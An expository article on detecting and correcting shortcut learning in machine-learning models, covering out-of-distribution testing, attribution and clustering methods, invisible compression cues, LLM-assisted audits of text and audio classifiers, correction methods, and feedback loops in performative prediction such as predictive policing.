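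The study's finding is compatible with *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a review of 110 studies published up to March 2026, which concludes that slides contain molecular information. A slide can carry traces of a mutation even if a model gets much of its AUROC from grade.

### Testing at another hospital

Testing a predictor on data from elsewhere is useful because nobody needs to identify the shortcut first. But performance can fall for many reasons other than a shortcut. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer* lists differences in staining, scanners, tissue preparation and patient mix, among others. Average performance at the new site can also hide a shortcut.

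In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) found several real datasets where models with higher accuracy on data like their training data did worse on data from elsewhere. Researchers had often found the opposite, and some had concluded that harmful shortcuts were rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) then showed, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that higher accuracy can go with worse results in part of a dataset even when the average over the whole dataset shows the usual pattern.

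Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of the outside data on which the better models do worse:

1. The researchers train many different models on the original data and measure each one's accuracy on new cases from the same sources. This is its home accuracy.
2. They record which of the outside cases each model classifies correctly.
3. They fix the size of the subset and give every outside case a weight between 0 and 1. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on the subset as negative as possible.
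4. They use 60% of the models to choose the subset and 20% to tune the procedure. The final correlation comes from the remaining 20%.

In their chest X-ray experiment, 1,800 models learned from four collections to tell normal images from abnormal ones. The outside data were 71,433 images from a single institution. The table shows the correlation between home accuracy and accuracy on subsets chosen in three ways:

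| Images in the subset | OODSelect | Random choice | Most often misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | −0.98 | 0.84 | −0.44 |
| 40,000 | −0.97 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| All 71,433 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Jarvis (2026) reports this result in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, an article for MIT News, saying that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The 75% figure refers to the subset of 55,000 images, and one patient can have several images. The result is a correlation across models, meaning that models with higher accuracy at the first hospital tended to do worse on these images. It does not show how much worse they did, or that the best model came last.

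In an invented example, 77% of the outside images belong to one group and the rest to another. Model A is right on 78% of the larger group and 50% of the smaller one. Model B, which has the higher home accuracy, is right on 76% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller one. B is only 2 points worse on the larger group, and its overall accuracy is 76.9%, compared with 71.6% for A. A hospital would reasonably prefer B unless errors on the larger group were much more serious.

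The size of the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation varied widely. It contained only 6% of the outside images for drawings of objects, but about half of the comments for a test of toxic online comments.

### Whether the selection creates the effect

A search through thousands of images for a negative correlation might find one by chance, and this would be easy with only two models. Suppose that neither model uses a shortcut, that A is right on 75% of the images and B on 80%, and that their errors are unrelated. B is right and A is wrong on 20% of the images. If a researcher discards those, A is right on 94% of the remaining images and B on only 75%, so the better model now looks much worse.

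Testing on held-out models is a good safeguard against selecting images that the first models just happened to get wrong, because those images would not systematically defeat the better models in a new group. The negative correlation also persisted, though weaker, when the researchers used some families of network architecture to choose the subset and others to test it. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full data, so a smaller sample alone does not cause the reversal. Something about the selected images must make models with higher home accuracy more likely to fail.

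That property is not necessarily a shortcut. If an image is mislabelled, a better model is more likely to recognise the disease correctly and so be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that difficulty and label errors do not explain their results, because the correlation was usually near zero among the most misclassified images. But among the 2,500 to 10,000 most misclassified X-rays, the correlation was between −0.30 and −0.44, so label errors may contribute.

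A moderate number of mislabelled images, or of images with a misleading feature, could make the correlation negative across a much larger subset, because the method can leave out images on which better models do better and fill the subset with images on which all models perform about equally. The figure of 55,000 is therefore better read as the size of the largest subset with a clear reversal than as a count of images affected by shortcuts.

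The researchers held out models but not images, so to show that a subset represents a recognisable kind of patient, they would need to describe it and test the description on new images. They found differences in sex, race and medical devices, and report that a category of pleural conditions, which affect the lining of the lungs, was present in 68% of the selected images and 61% overall. These differences are real but too small to identify the patients at risk. Automated descriptions of the photographs in other datasets were inconsistent.

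Few hospitals could train 1,800 models to check one predictor. Salaudeen and colleagues have published their subsets for others to use as test sets, but a hospital checking a predictor on its own data will usually have to start with groups where its doctors suspect a problem.

### Shortcuts that these tests miss

An outside test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut works badly there. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) derives a simple formula for a model that uses either a core feature or a shortcut:

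extra error from using the shortcut = (γ − ρ) / 2

Here γ is the correlation between the core feature and the label, and ρ is the correlation between the shortcut and the label at the test site. For evenly split yes-or-no labels, the formula equals the core feature's accuracy minus the shortcut's accuracy. Suppose the core feature is right 90% of the time everywhere, and the shortcut is right 95% of the time in training. At an outside hospital where the shortcut is right 91% of the time, a model that uses the shortcut still scores 1 point higher than one that uses the core feature. It scores lower only where the shortcut's accuracy falls below 90%. At a site where the shortcut is no better than guessing, its error rate is 40 points higher.

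Adding data from more hospitals does not help if they all share the shortcut, as they do with chest drains. Testing the model separately on patients without drains would expose the shortcut, but only if the records show who had one. None of these methods is likely to find an unrecorded shortcut that holds at every site.

A dataset audit has the opposite weakness, because it can flag attributes that the model doesn't use. Drenkow and colleagues also trained a skin lesion classifier and tried to recover each attribute from its internal features. They recovered the year of collection with an F1 score (a measure of classification performance with a maximum of 1) of 0.98. They also recovered the patient's sex, with a score of 0.77, although sex had a utility of only 0.003 and could hardly have improved the predictions. A model may therefore contain information that has little effect on its output.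 To establish that a model relies on a feature, an auditor needs a counterfactual edit, such as the swapped markers on the COVID-19 X-rays.

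## Finding shortcuts by probing the model, and removing them

Swapping the left-right markers on COVID-19 X-rays showed that the models relied on them, but someone had to suspect the markers first. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can search for possible shortcuts and then test them.

### Attribution maps

Attribution maps can suggest candidates, as they did when they highlighted the corners of the chest X-rays. Some methods for making these maps hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, while others measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation instead works backwards from the output. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the rule by which each neuron divides its relevance R among the neurons that feed it:

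R_j = R · z_j / Σ z

Here z_j is neuron j's contribution, and Σ z is the sum of all contributions. A neuron with a relevance of 2 that received contributions of 3 and 1 passes on 1.5 and 0.5. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a map whose values add up to the model's output.

In one of Delzer and Bender's examples, a network learned to recognise smiles from photographs with a watermark in the corner, which was usually bolder on the smiling faces. The maps highlighted the watermark, and on some smiling faces they did not highlight the shape of the mouth at all.

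Somebody still has to judge which parts of an image ought to matter. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, partly automate this for networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. Their method deletes each of the 196 patches in turn and records how far the model's confidence in the correct class falls. It then divides the average drop for patches outside the object by the average drop for patches inside it, using a box that a person drew around the object. A ratio above 1 suggests that the model relies more on the surroundings than on the object. (Deleting a patch is safer than blacking it out, because a network may react to the black square itself.)

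This test could miss a cue that fills most of the image, like the hospital signature in the pneumonia X-rays, because deleting any one patch would probably have little effect on the prediction.

### Clustering the maps

Someone who looks through a few dozen maps can easily miss a shortcut that appears in one image in fifty. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) sorts the maps of a whole dataset into groups, in four steps:

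1. Compute an attribution map for every image, usually one class at a time.
2. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and link each map to its nearest neighbours.
3. Use these links to place every map as a point in a space with few dimensions, so that closely linked maps end up near each other.
4. Look for clusters of points, and have a person decide whether each cluster reflects a valid way of recognising the class.

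Delzer and Bender illustrate this with handwritten digits, where half of the zeros were red and all the other digits were white. The maps for the zeros formed two clusters, one for images the network recognised by colour and one for images it recognised by shape.

SpRAy did much worse on harder material. In one version of the smile photographs, 10 of the 500 unsmiling faces had a bold watermark. SpRAy put 30 faces in the watermarked group, but only 20% of them belonged there. When the task was to recognise blond hair and the misleading cue was gender, the researchers got no usable groups. Standard clustering algorithms almost never worked, so the researchers usually drew the group boundaries by hand on a plot. They knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't know it would have got the same result.

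In some of the cases where SpRAy failed, it still found cues that nobody had planted. The photographs of blond people often clustered by background colour, and some tissue images clustered by a black bar that covered part of the picture. SpRAy can therefore reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected, at least when the shortcut is easy to see. But here the conspicuous cues also hid the ones the researchers knew were harmful.

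### Cues that people cannot see

A common objection is that explanation methods confirm shortcuts people already suspect but often miss others. One reason is that a saliency map can look sensible regardless of what the model has learned. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) cite a 2018 finding by Adebayo and colleagues that some methods produce similar maps even after the model's weights have been randomised. Bacha and George add that a map for an image of a zebra may highlight the stripes without showing whether the model learned them from zebras or from something else in the training data.

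A map also shows where the model found its evidence, but not what the evidence was. This matters most for cues that people cannot see. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the faint traces that cameras and image processing, such as JPEG compression, leave in a photograph's pixels. These traces can predict what a photograph shows. In a web collection of about 40 million captioned images with camera data, pictures of football tended to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

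To test whether networks learn such links, the researchers defined 22 compression settings and randomly assigned one to each class of photograph in ImageNet. They varied the share of training images compressed with their class's setting and gave the rest a random one. As the link got stronger, the networks got better at identifying the compression setting. When the link was strong, they also got worse at classifying ordinary test photographs. But their accuracy rose on test photographs with the same link as the training data, so an evaluation on data from the same source would have shown an improvement.

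Stojnić and colleagues measured how much a model relies on image compression by recompressing photographs. They classified each test photograph by its most similar training photographs under two conditions. In the first, only training photographs of the correct class had the same compression as the test photograph. In the second, only those of the other classes did. The gap in accuracy between the two conditions shows how much compression interferes with the model's recognition of the subject. Recompression is a counterfactual edit that works even though people can't see the change.

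Natural associations are weaker than the artificial ones but seem to have the same effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between compression and class was 0.047 in the standard version of ImageNet and 0.067 in a larger one, and networks trained on the larger version were consistently more sensitive to compression traces. The training methods also differed slightly, so this comparison is loose. A stricter comparison used three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, with associations between camera data and topic of 0.17, 0.26 and 0.40. The network trained on the set with the strongest association was the most affected by the type of camera.

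Attribution maps, which the main experiments did not include, would not easily reveal that a model relies on compression. Compression affects every pixel, including those of the object, so the map could still be centred on the object. SpRAy might separate the images by compression if it used maps from the network's inner layers, but a person looking at the clusters would see no difference between them. A dataset audit is more promising, provided that somebody kept the camera and file data.

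### Naming the cue in sound

Reading thousands of maps is slow, and maps of sound are hard to interpret by eye. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, use language models to describe what the maps pick out. Their pipeline silences 100-millisecond pieces of a recording to find those that affect the prediction most, and keeps the top tenth. Six models that can process audio describe these pieces. Another language model condenses the descriptions of 30 recordings per class into five concepts, which must be typical of that class and not of the others. The pipeline reports a concept only if it emerges from the descriptions of at least three of the six models.

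The researchers tested this on classifiers for applause, dogs, birds, cars and liquids. For each sound, they trained one classifier on recordings that also contained a second sound, such as laughter with the applause, and one on recordings without it. They counted a shortcut as learned if the first classifier did significantly worse on recordings without the second sound. Scores are the average of the accuracy on the target class and on all the other classes:

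| Target and second sound | Score with second sound | Score without it | Concept reported for the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.94 | 0.87 | Laughter |
| Car, male speech | 0.90 | 0.77 | Male speech |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.85 | 0.58 | Speaking |
| Bird, wind | 0.89 | 0.71 | Continuous sound |
| Dog, clock | 0.79 | 0.80 | None |

The pipeline clearly identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, it output only a "continuous sound", which an auditor would have to identify by listening. The evidence for that shortcut is also the weakest. The bird classifier trained without wind scored 0.76 on recordings without wind and 0.85 on those with it, so the windy recordings seem easier in general. This could account for about half of the drop from 0.89 to 0.71.

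Bolaños and colleagues report no false alarms, meaning that the second sound never appeared among the concepts for the six classifiers that had not learned it. An auditor who did not know the second sound would have more concepts to check. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the pipeline listed "beep", "crowd noise" and "explosion" besides applause. Crowd noise was present, since 21 of the 30 recordings had crowd labels, but the explosion was probably a misidentified burst of clapping. Because the pipeline lists what is audible in the influential moments, it cannot determine which sound the classifier used if laughter and applause overlap.

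### From a pattern to a tested shortcut

UNMASK, a system for text classifiers, adds the missing test. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) applied it to BERT and RoBERTa, two small language models from the late 2010s. Both were trained on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Crowd workers helped create the data, and their habits left patterns in it. For example, the second sentence often contains a negation when it contradicts the first.

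In the first stage, GPT-4o receives training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposes up to five surface patterns per batch as candidate shortcuts. Each pattern comes with a line of code that returns true or false for any pair of sentences, for example by checking whether they share more than two words. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, compares the code with the pattern's description, and GPT-4o rewrites code that does not match. Of the 625 candidates, 172 distinct and working ones remained.

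In the second stage, UNMASK runs every line of code on 5,000 examples and computes an odds ratio for each pattern and label. This is the odds of the label among examples with the pattern, divided by the odds among examples without it. Suppose 53% of pairs with a negation are contradictions, compared with 28% of other pairs. The odds are then 0.53/0.47 = 1.13 and 0.28/0.72 = 0.39, and the odds ratio is 2.9. A pattern must have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and be statistically significant, first on 70% of the examples and then on the remaining 30%. UNMASK selects the final ten patterns using a score that combines the odds ratio with how common and how precise each pattern is.

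The third stage is the first to involve the classifier. It starts with examples where the pattern points to the wrong label, such as a negated sentence that contradicts nothing, and checks whether the classifier predicts the associated label unusually often. Both models did so for all ten patterns. But those sentences may differ from others in more than the negation, so UNMASK then makes counterfactual edits. If the first sentence is "The man left the house at noon", GPT-4o might change the second from "The man did not leave the house" to "The man stayed in the house all day", which removes the negation but keeps the contradiction. The code confirms that the pattern has disappeared, and Qwen3-32B checks that the correct label is unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava count a pattern as a shortcut if these edits lower the predicted probability of the associated label by more than 3 percentage points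 on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

The edits confirmed nine of the ten patterns for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The largest effect came from reducing the number of words the sentences shared, which lowered the probability that BERT assigned to "follows" by 15 points.

Ravuru and Srivastava use the word "never" to explain why the third stage is necessary. They give it an odds ratio of 2.86 for contradiction and point out that this number describes the dataset, so it cannot establish whether BERT uses the word. Their argument is right, but "never" illustrates it poorly. In their detailed results, 2.86 is the odds ratio for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never", and both BERT and RoBERTa relied on that list. A better example is the pattern in which the first sentence contains "there", "was", "is" or "are" and the second contains "no" or "none". Its odds ratio is higher, at 5.39.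 Both models had learned from the same data, but removing the pattern lowered BERT's probability of contradiction by about 7 points and had no detectable effect on RoBERTa.

The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. It failed the test for both models, and the researchers take this as evidence that models don't always rely on a strong correlation. That seems too confident. Only 27 usable edits were available, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two of the patterns that passed, so the result is better read as inconclusive.

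Sentiment classification served as a check on the method. The statistics again selected ten patterns in each of two collections of film reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. UNMASK could test five of these patterns in one collection and eight in the other, and confirmed none as shortcuts. The patterns were all words of praise or criticism, such as "superb" or "terrible", which are legitimate evidence of sentiment. An edit that replaces "terrible" but keeps the review negative has to leave other negative words in place, so a competent classifier's output should barely change. The result suggests that the method doesn't readily raise false alarms. It doesn't show that sentiment classifiers have no shortcuts, because the candidates did not include cues such as a director's name. The test also covered only BERT, trained once per collection.

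A confirmed pattern is not necessarily a fault, either. In a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not, UNMASK confirmed all ten of its patterns for both models. Six included identity words, such as names of religions or ethnic groups, and penalising a comment for these is clearly wrong. But the largest effect, 67 points, came from insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are arguably core features of toxicity. A person has to decide which patterns are faults, because the edits test only whether the model relies on them.

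Edits by a language model are also imperfect. A human reviewer found that 94 of 100 accepted edits kept the correct label. If an example contained several patterns, the system usually removed them together, so the measured drop is an upper limit on each pattern's effect. The search also misses patterns that do not fit in a line of code, such as topic or writing style. But a full search on the sentence pairs cost less than $10, so the method is worth trying on text classifiers.

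### Ways of removing a shortcut

Once an auditor has named a shortcut, developers can divide the training data into groups by label and cue, as with waterbirds on land. Group Distributionally Robust Optimisation (Group DRO) uses these groups to change what training minimises. Instead of the average loss over all cases, it minimises the loss of the group where the model does worst:

minimise max over groups g of (average loss in g)

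In practice, each step of Group DRO training uses all groups and gives more weight to those with high losses. A large network can satisfy this objective by memorising the few cases in a small group, so Group DRO needs early stopping or a strong penalty on large parameter values.

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) is based on the assumption that a network's earlier layers have learned the core feature along with the shortcut, and that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. Developers therefore retrain only the last layer, using a small dataset with the same number of cases from each group. Ideally, these cases were not used in the network's original training.

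Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) uses an image generator to make small, realistic changes to each training image until the model changes its prediction. A teacher, normally a human expert, then decides whether the true class has also changed. For example, if a bolder watermark makes the model predict a smile but the mouth is the same, the teacher keeps the label "not smiling". CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with that label, as an example of the rare combination that the model got wrong. The method does not need groups, and it works even if the original data contain no such case.

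The lines of code from UNMASK can also define groups, so people don't have to label them by hand. On the toxic comments, DFR with these groups raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Earlier work with hand-labelled groups reached 70.1%. On the sentence pairs, DFR did not help. The best result came from giving rare combinations extra weight and training BERT alongside a simple model that is given only the shortcuts, so that BERT is less likely to learn them. Together, the two methods raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on a test set designed to make shared words misleading.

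Removing a shortcut can also shift errors from one kind to another. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on the comments alongside such a shortcut model, using either groups from UNMASK or groups based on single words. For each of the eight identity groups, the UNMASK groups led to fewer false alarms on harmless comments but more missed abuse. A rule that deletes comments scoring above a threshold would then remove fewer harmless posts but leave more abuse online.

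Developers can try to destroy invisible cues, such as traces of compression and camera type, during training. Stojnić and colleagues found that randomly changing colours, blurring images and converting them to greyscale greatly reduced sensitivity to both. One network's accuracy on sketches of ImageNet objects rose from 26.4% to 30.0%. In another experiment, they added a layer to finished models and trained it to hide the compression setting, which also made the models less sensitive to resizing and to the camera. This is encouraging because earlier work on visible cues found that suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another.

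### A comparison with very few exceptions

New correction methods usually look good in the papers that introduce them, often on datasets with hundreds of cases in the smallest group. Delzer and Bender chose harder conditions, closer to those of a small medical study. They used five image tasks:

- telling dark squares from bright ones, with background brightness as the misleading cue
- recognising smiles, with the watermark as the cue
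- recognising blond hair, with gender as the cue
- detecting breast cancer in tissue from two hospitals, whose images differed in colour
- judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size as the cue

For each of the first four tasks, the researchers built two datasets of 1,000 images, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, which left two minority groups, each with eight training images and two validation images. In the asymmetric version, the cue was misleading for only one class, so there was one minority group. The follicle dataset, with 1,507 images, had a natural, less extreme imbalance. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each of the nine datasets and then tried to correct each model.

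Besides the three methods above, they tested two that look for a direction in the network's internal features along which images with the cue differ from images without it. P-ClArC removes the differences along this direction, while RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for reacting to it. The table shows the average of the accuracies in the four groups, except in its last row. The two bottom rows are averages over all nine datasets, calculated from the published results:

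| | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Smiles, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Blond hair, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Cancer, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Cancer, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
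| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| All nine, average group | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| All nine, worst group | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD was best on six of the nine datasets and second on two, but its lead was much smaller in the worst group. On the symmetric version of the cancer images, its worst-group accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 68.7% for RR-ClArC. On the asymmetric version it was 36.2%, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. The researchers could not find out why, because they lacked the expert knowledge of tissue needed to judge whether the generated images were realistic.

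The comparison also favours CFKD because its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, so CFKD indirectly benefited from cases that the other methods never received. A good pathologist might teach it equally well, but the study did not test this. Bender co-invented CFKD, and both researchers have published on it, so a comparison by an unconnected group would be valuable.

DFR, by contrast, was at a disadvantage because the researchers, to treat all methods equally, did not reserve new images for it. Outside the follicle dataset, it retrained on 32 images that the network had already seen. The network usually classified all 32 correctly already, so the loss was close to zero and the last layer barely changed. On the follicle dataset, where DFR had 93 images per group, it came second. Its low average therefore reflects the lack of data more than the method itself.

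Every method except CFKD also needs group labels, which the researchers at first supplied from their own knowledge. When they used labels from SpRAy instead, results usually got worse. On the follicles, RR-ClArC fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, lower than with no correction. For four of the nine datasets, SpRAy's labels were too poor to use.

### Choosing a model on two images

Most correction methods have settings, such as the layer to modify or the strength of a penalty. Practitioners usually try many combinations and keep the one that does best on the validation data. In the symmetric datasets, each minority group had only two validation images, so its measured accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Misclassifying one of these images lowered the average accuracy over the four groups by 12.5 points.

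Suppose a badly corrected model is right on 30% of minority cases. It classifies all four minority images in the validation set correctly with a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. That sounds negligible, but a search over 150 combinations, which is roughly how many the search for P-ClArC covered, would produce at least one such lucky model about 70% of the time if their errors were independent. A well-corrected model that is right on 80% of minority cases has only a 41% chance of getting all four right. The search can therefore easily prefer a bad model to a good one. (Models from the same search tend to make similar mistakes, so the real risk of a lucky winner is probably lower.)

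Delzer and Bender saw this happen. On the asymmetric blond-hair images, P-ClArC did best on the validation data when it changed the first layer, but changing the sixth would have been best on the test data. With SpRAy's labels on the symmetric smile images, the search chose an RR-ClArC model that scored 57.0% on the test data. Another of the top 20 candidates did about as well as the best model with correct labels, which reached 68.7%. On the squares, where two images represent a group fairly well, validation and test results mostly agreed.

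Methods with few settings are less exposed to this problem, which may explain why Group DRO gave modest but steady improvements. CFKD avoids it by choosing the model whose changed predictions the teacher most often agrees with. Otherwise, the remedy is to validate on more minority cases. With 100 images in a group, the standard error of an accuracy near 80% would be 4 points, small enough to tell a good correction from a poor one. A hospital may gain more from finding another hundred such cases than from using a more sophisticated method.

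Corrections of this kind don't change what the model is trained to predict. Group DRO, for example, treats the recorded outcomes as correct, so if a hospital made asthma patients a separate group, the model would fit their low recorded death rate more closely. Even without any shortcut, it would predict risk under past care, not the effect of sending those patients home.

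## Predictors retrained on data that their own actions shaped

Organisations usually retrain a predictor on recent records to keep it accurate. If people have acted on its scores, those records partly reflect the scores.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Suppose that one group of applicants defaults 10% of the time at the normal interest rate and 14% of the time at a higher rate, and that the bank charges the higher rate when the predicted risk is above 11%. By chance, the training data contains a few extra defaults from this group, so the first predictor puts their risk at 12%. They pay the higher rate, 14% of them default, and the retrained predictor puts their risk at 14%. If the first prediction had been 10%,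 the bank would have charged the normal rate, 10% would have defaulted, and the prediction would have stayed at 10%.

In this loop, the action changes the outcome. An action can also change what gets recorded. If the bank rejects these applicants instead, it never learns whether they would have repaid. In a third loop, applicants change their own features to get a better score, for example by closing a credit line. All three can happen at once, but they need different remedies.

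Unlike the self-fulfilling predictions described earlier, some predictions fail because the actions they trigger change the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) discusses hospitals that predict which patients will be readmitted and offer follow-up care to those at high risk. If the care works, fewer of these patients return, and a predictor retrained on the new records may rate them as low-risk. A hospital that then withdraws the care repeats the asthma error, but with a pattern that its own predictor produced.

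### Patrols that follow their own records

The best-known example of a feedback loop that affects which events are recorded is predictive policing, in which software uses past incidents to decide where officers patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes incidents that residents report from those that officers discover on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only where the software has sent them.

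The researchers model this with an urn. A precinct has one officer and two areas, A and B, and the urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day, somebody draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. Patrols are therefore proportional to recorded crime, whereas the researchers want them to be proportional to actual crime.

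If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should visit them equally often. But the long-run share of red balls is random, and its distribution depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. The two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379. If their true rates were equal and the urn started with these numbers, the officer would end up visiting the first area about 62% of the time, and more data would not correct the imbalance.

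Ensign and colleagues prove that if the rates differ, the share of patrols sent to the area with more crime tends to 100%. Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and at first visits them equally often. Then 52.4% of new records come from B, which is its correct share. But patrols follow the records, so B soon gets more than half of the visits. Its share of new records then rises above 52.4%, which draws still more patrols to B.

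When the rates are this close, however, the system approaches that limit very slowly. If each area starts with 100 records, B's share takes about 134,000 patrols to reach 60%. The more immediate problem is that any imbalance in the original records persists. Patrols concentrate faster when the rates differ more, or when the system discards old records. PredPol, which was used in Los Angeles and other American cities, did this by training on a limited window of past incidents. In a simulation with Oakland's estimated rates of drug use and gradual forgetting of old records, the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the urn converged on sending it all of them when only discovered incidents counted.

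Reports from residents weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is there. When reported and discovered incidents had equal weight, the simulated patrols were still divided wrongly between the two areas, but the first area's share was only 3 points too high, at about 60%, according to the researchers' formula. This assumes that residents of both areas report crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that real reporting varies by area and type of crime.

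Their correction changes only the data that enter the system. Suppose the officer visits A on 90 of 100 days and B on the other 10, and discovers a crime on 10% of visits to either. The records then contain nine crimes in A and one in B. The correction discards each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols, so it drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. On average, 0.9 crimes remain from each area, which correctly reflects their equal rates.

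An alternative is to keep every record and divide each area's number of discoveries by its share of patrols, as survey statisticians do with the Horvitz-Thompson estimator. This gives 9 / 0.9 = 10 for A and 1 / 0.1 = 10 for B. This method uses all the data, but one chance discovery in B counts as much as nine in A. Both methods in effect replace the number of discoveries with the number per visit. The loop runs away because the original system uses the raw count as a measure of crime.

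The researchers also applied their filter to PredPol's inputs in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without the filter, PredPol's predictions fluctuated widely and did not converge to the correct ratio. With it, the predictions were still noisy but fluctuated around the correct ratio.

The correction works only if every area has some chance of a visit. The simulations chose the area by a weighted coin toss, whereas Ensign and colleagues describe PredPol as sending officers to the areas with the highest predictions. An area that officers never visit has no discoveries to reweight, just as the tumour centre had no untreated patients to learn from. The urn model also leaves out deterrence. Perdomo and colleagues note that patrols may prevent crime. If they do, they change the amount of crime as well as the records of it, and the corrected data would show how much crime occurs under the current patrols.

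### People who change their features

When people know what a predictor rewards, they may change their features to suit it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects students by the number of books in their parents' home, because this number correlates with success at school. Parents could then fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

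The researchers treat this as a game in which the institution publishes its rule, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more than the change costs. Suppose a place at the school is worth the price of 50 books to every family, and the school wants families who own more than 100. If it asks for 101 books, every family with more than 51 gains by buying the rest. A school that anticipates this can ask for 150, which is worthwhile only for families who already own more than 100. The rule is accurate again, but families with between 101 and 149 books have to buy some that they don't need.

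Hardt and colleagues give efficient methods for finding such rules when costs have a simple structure, as they do here. With arbitrary costs, even an approximately optimal rule is generally intractable to compute. The institution also has to estimate the costs. In a test on spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when the cost estimates were quite wrong and there was little gaming. Keeping the rule secret is a less reliable defence, because details leak and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions.

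The usual response is to retrain on the altered features. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with credit records from 18,357 people, who could change three of their ten features, including the number of open credit lines. The predictor stopped changing after a few rounds when the features were hard to change, but never settled when they were easy to change.

Changing a feature to get a better prediction can be gaming, or it can improve the outcome itself. A student who reads more to get into a school may also do better there, while one whose parents buy unread books will not. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) formally defines this distinction and proves that successfully rewarding improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. An institution therefore has to know which features affect the outcome, and a predictor's accuracy on past data cannot show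 this. The number of books in a student's home is useful to a researcher surveying schools, but it stops predicting success once a public admission rule depends on it.

People can also disrupt a prediction without trying to influence it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a navigation system that recommends the fastest way home from a concert. So many drivers follow the advice that the recommended road becomes congested.

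### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework that covers all these cases. Performative prediction is prediction that changes the distribution of what it predicts. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises when people use a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest possible loss on the data that its own use produces:

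θ_stable minimises, over all θ, the average loss of θ on D(θ_stable)

Retraining a stable model on its own data gives the same model back. In the bank example, both 10% and 14% are stable scores.

Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point:

ε < γ / β

When the model's parameters change by some distance, the distribution of the data shifts by at most ε times that distance, where ε is called the sensitivity. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum, and β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change. Each retraining leaves the model at most εβ/γ times as far from the stable model as it was before. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds leave at most a thousandth of the original distance, but if it is 0.9, they can leave up to 35%.

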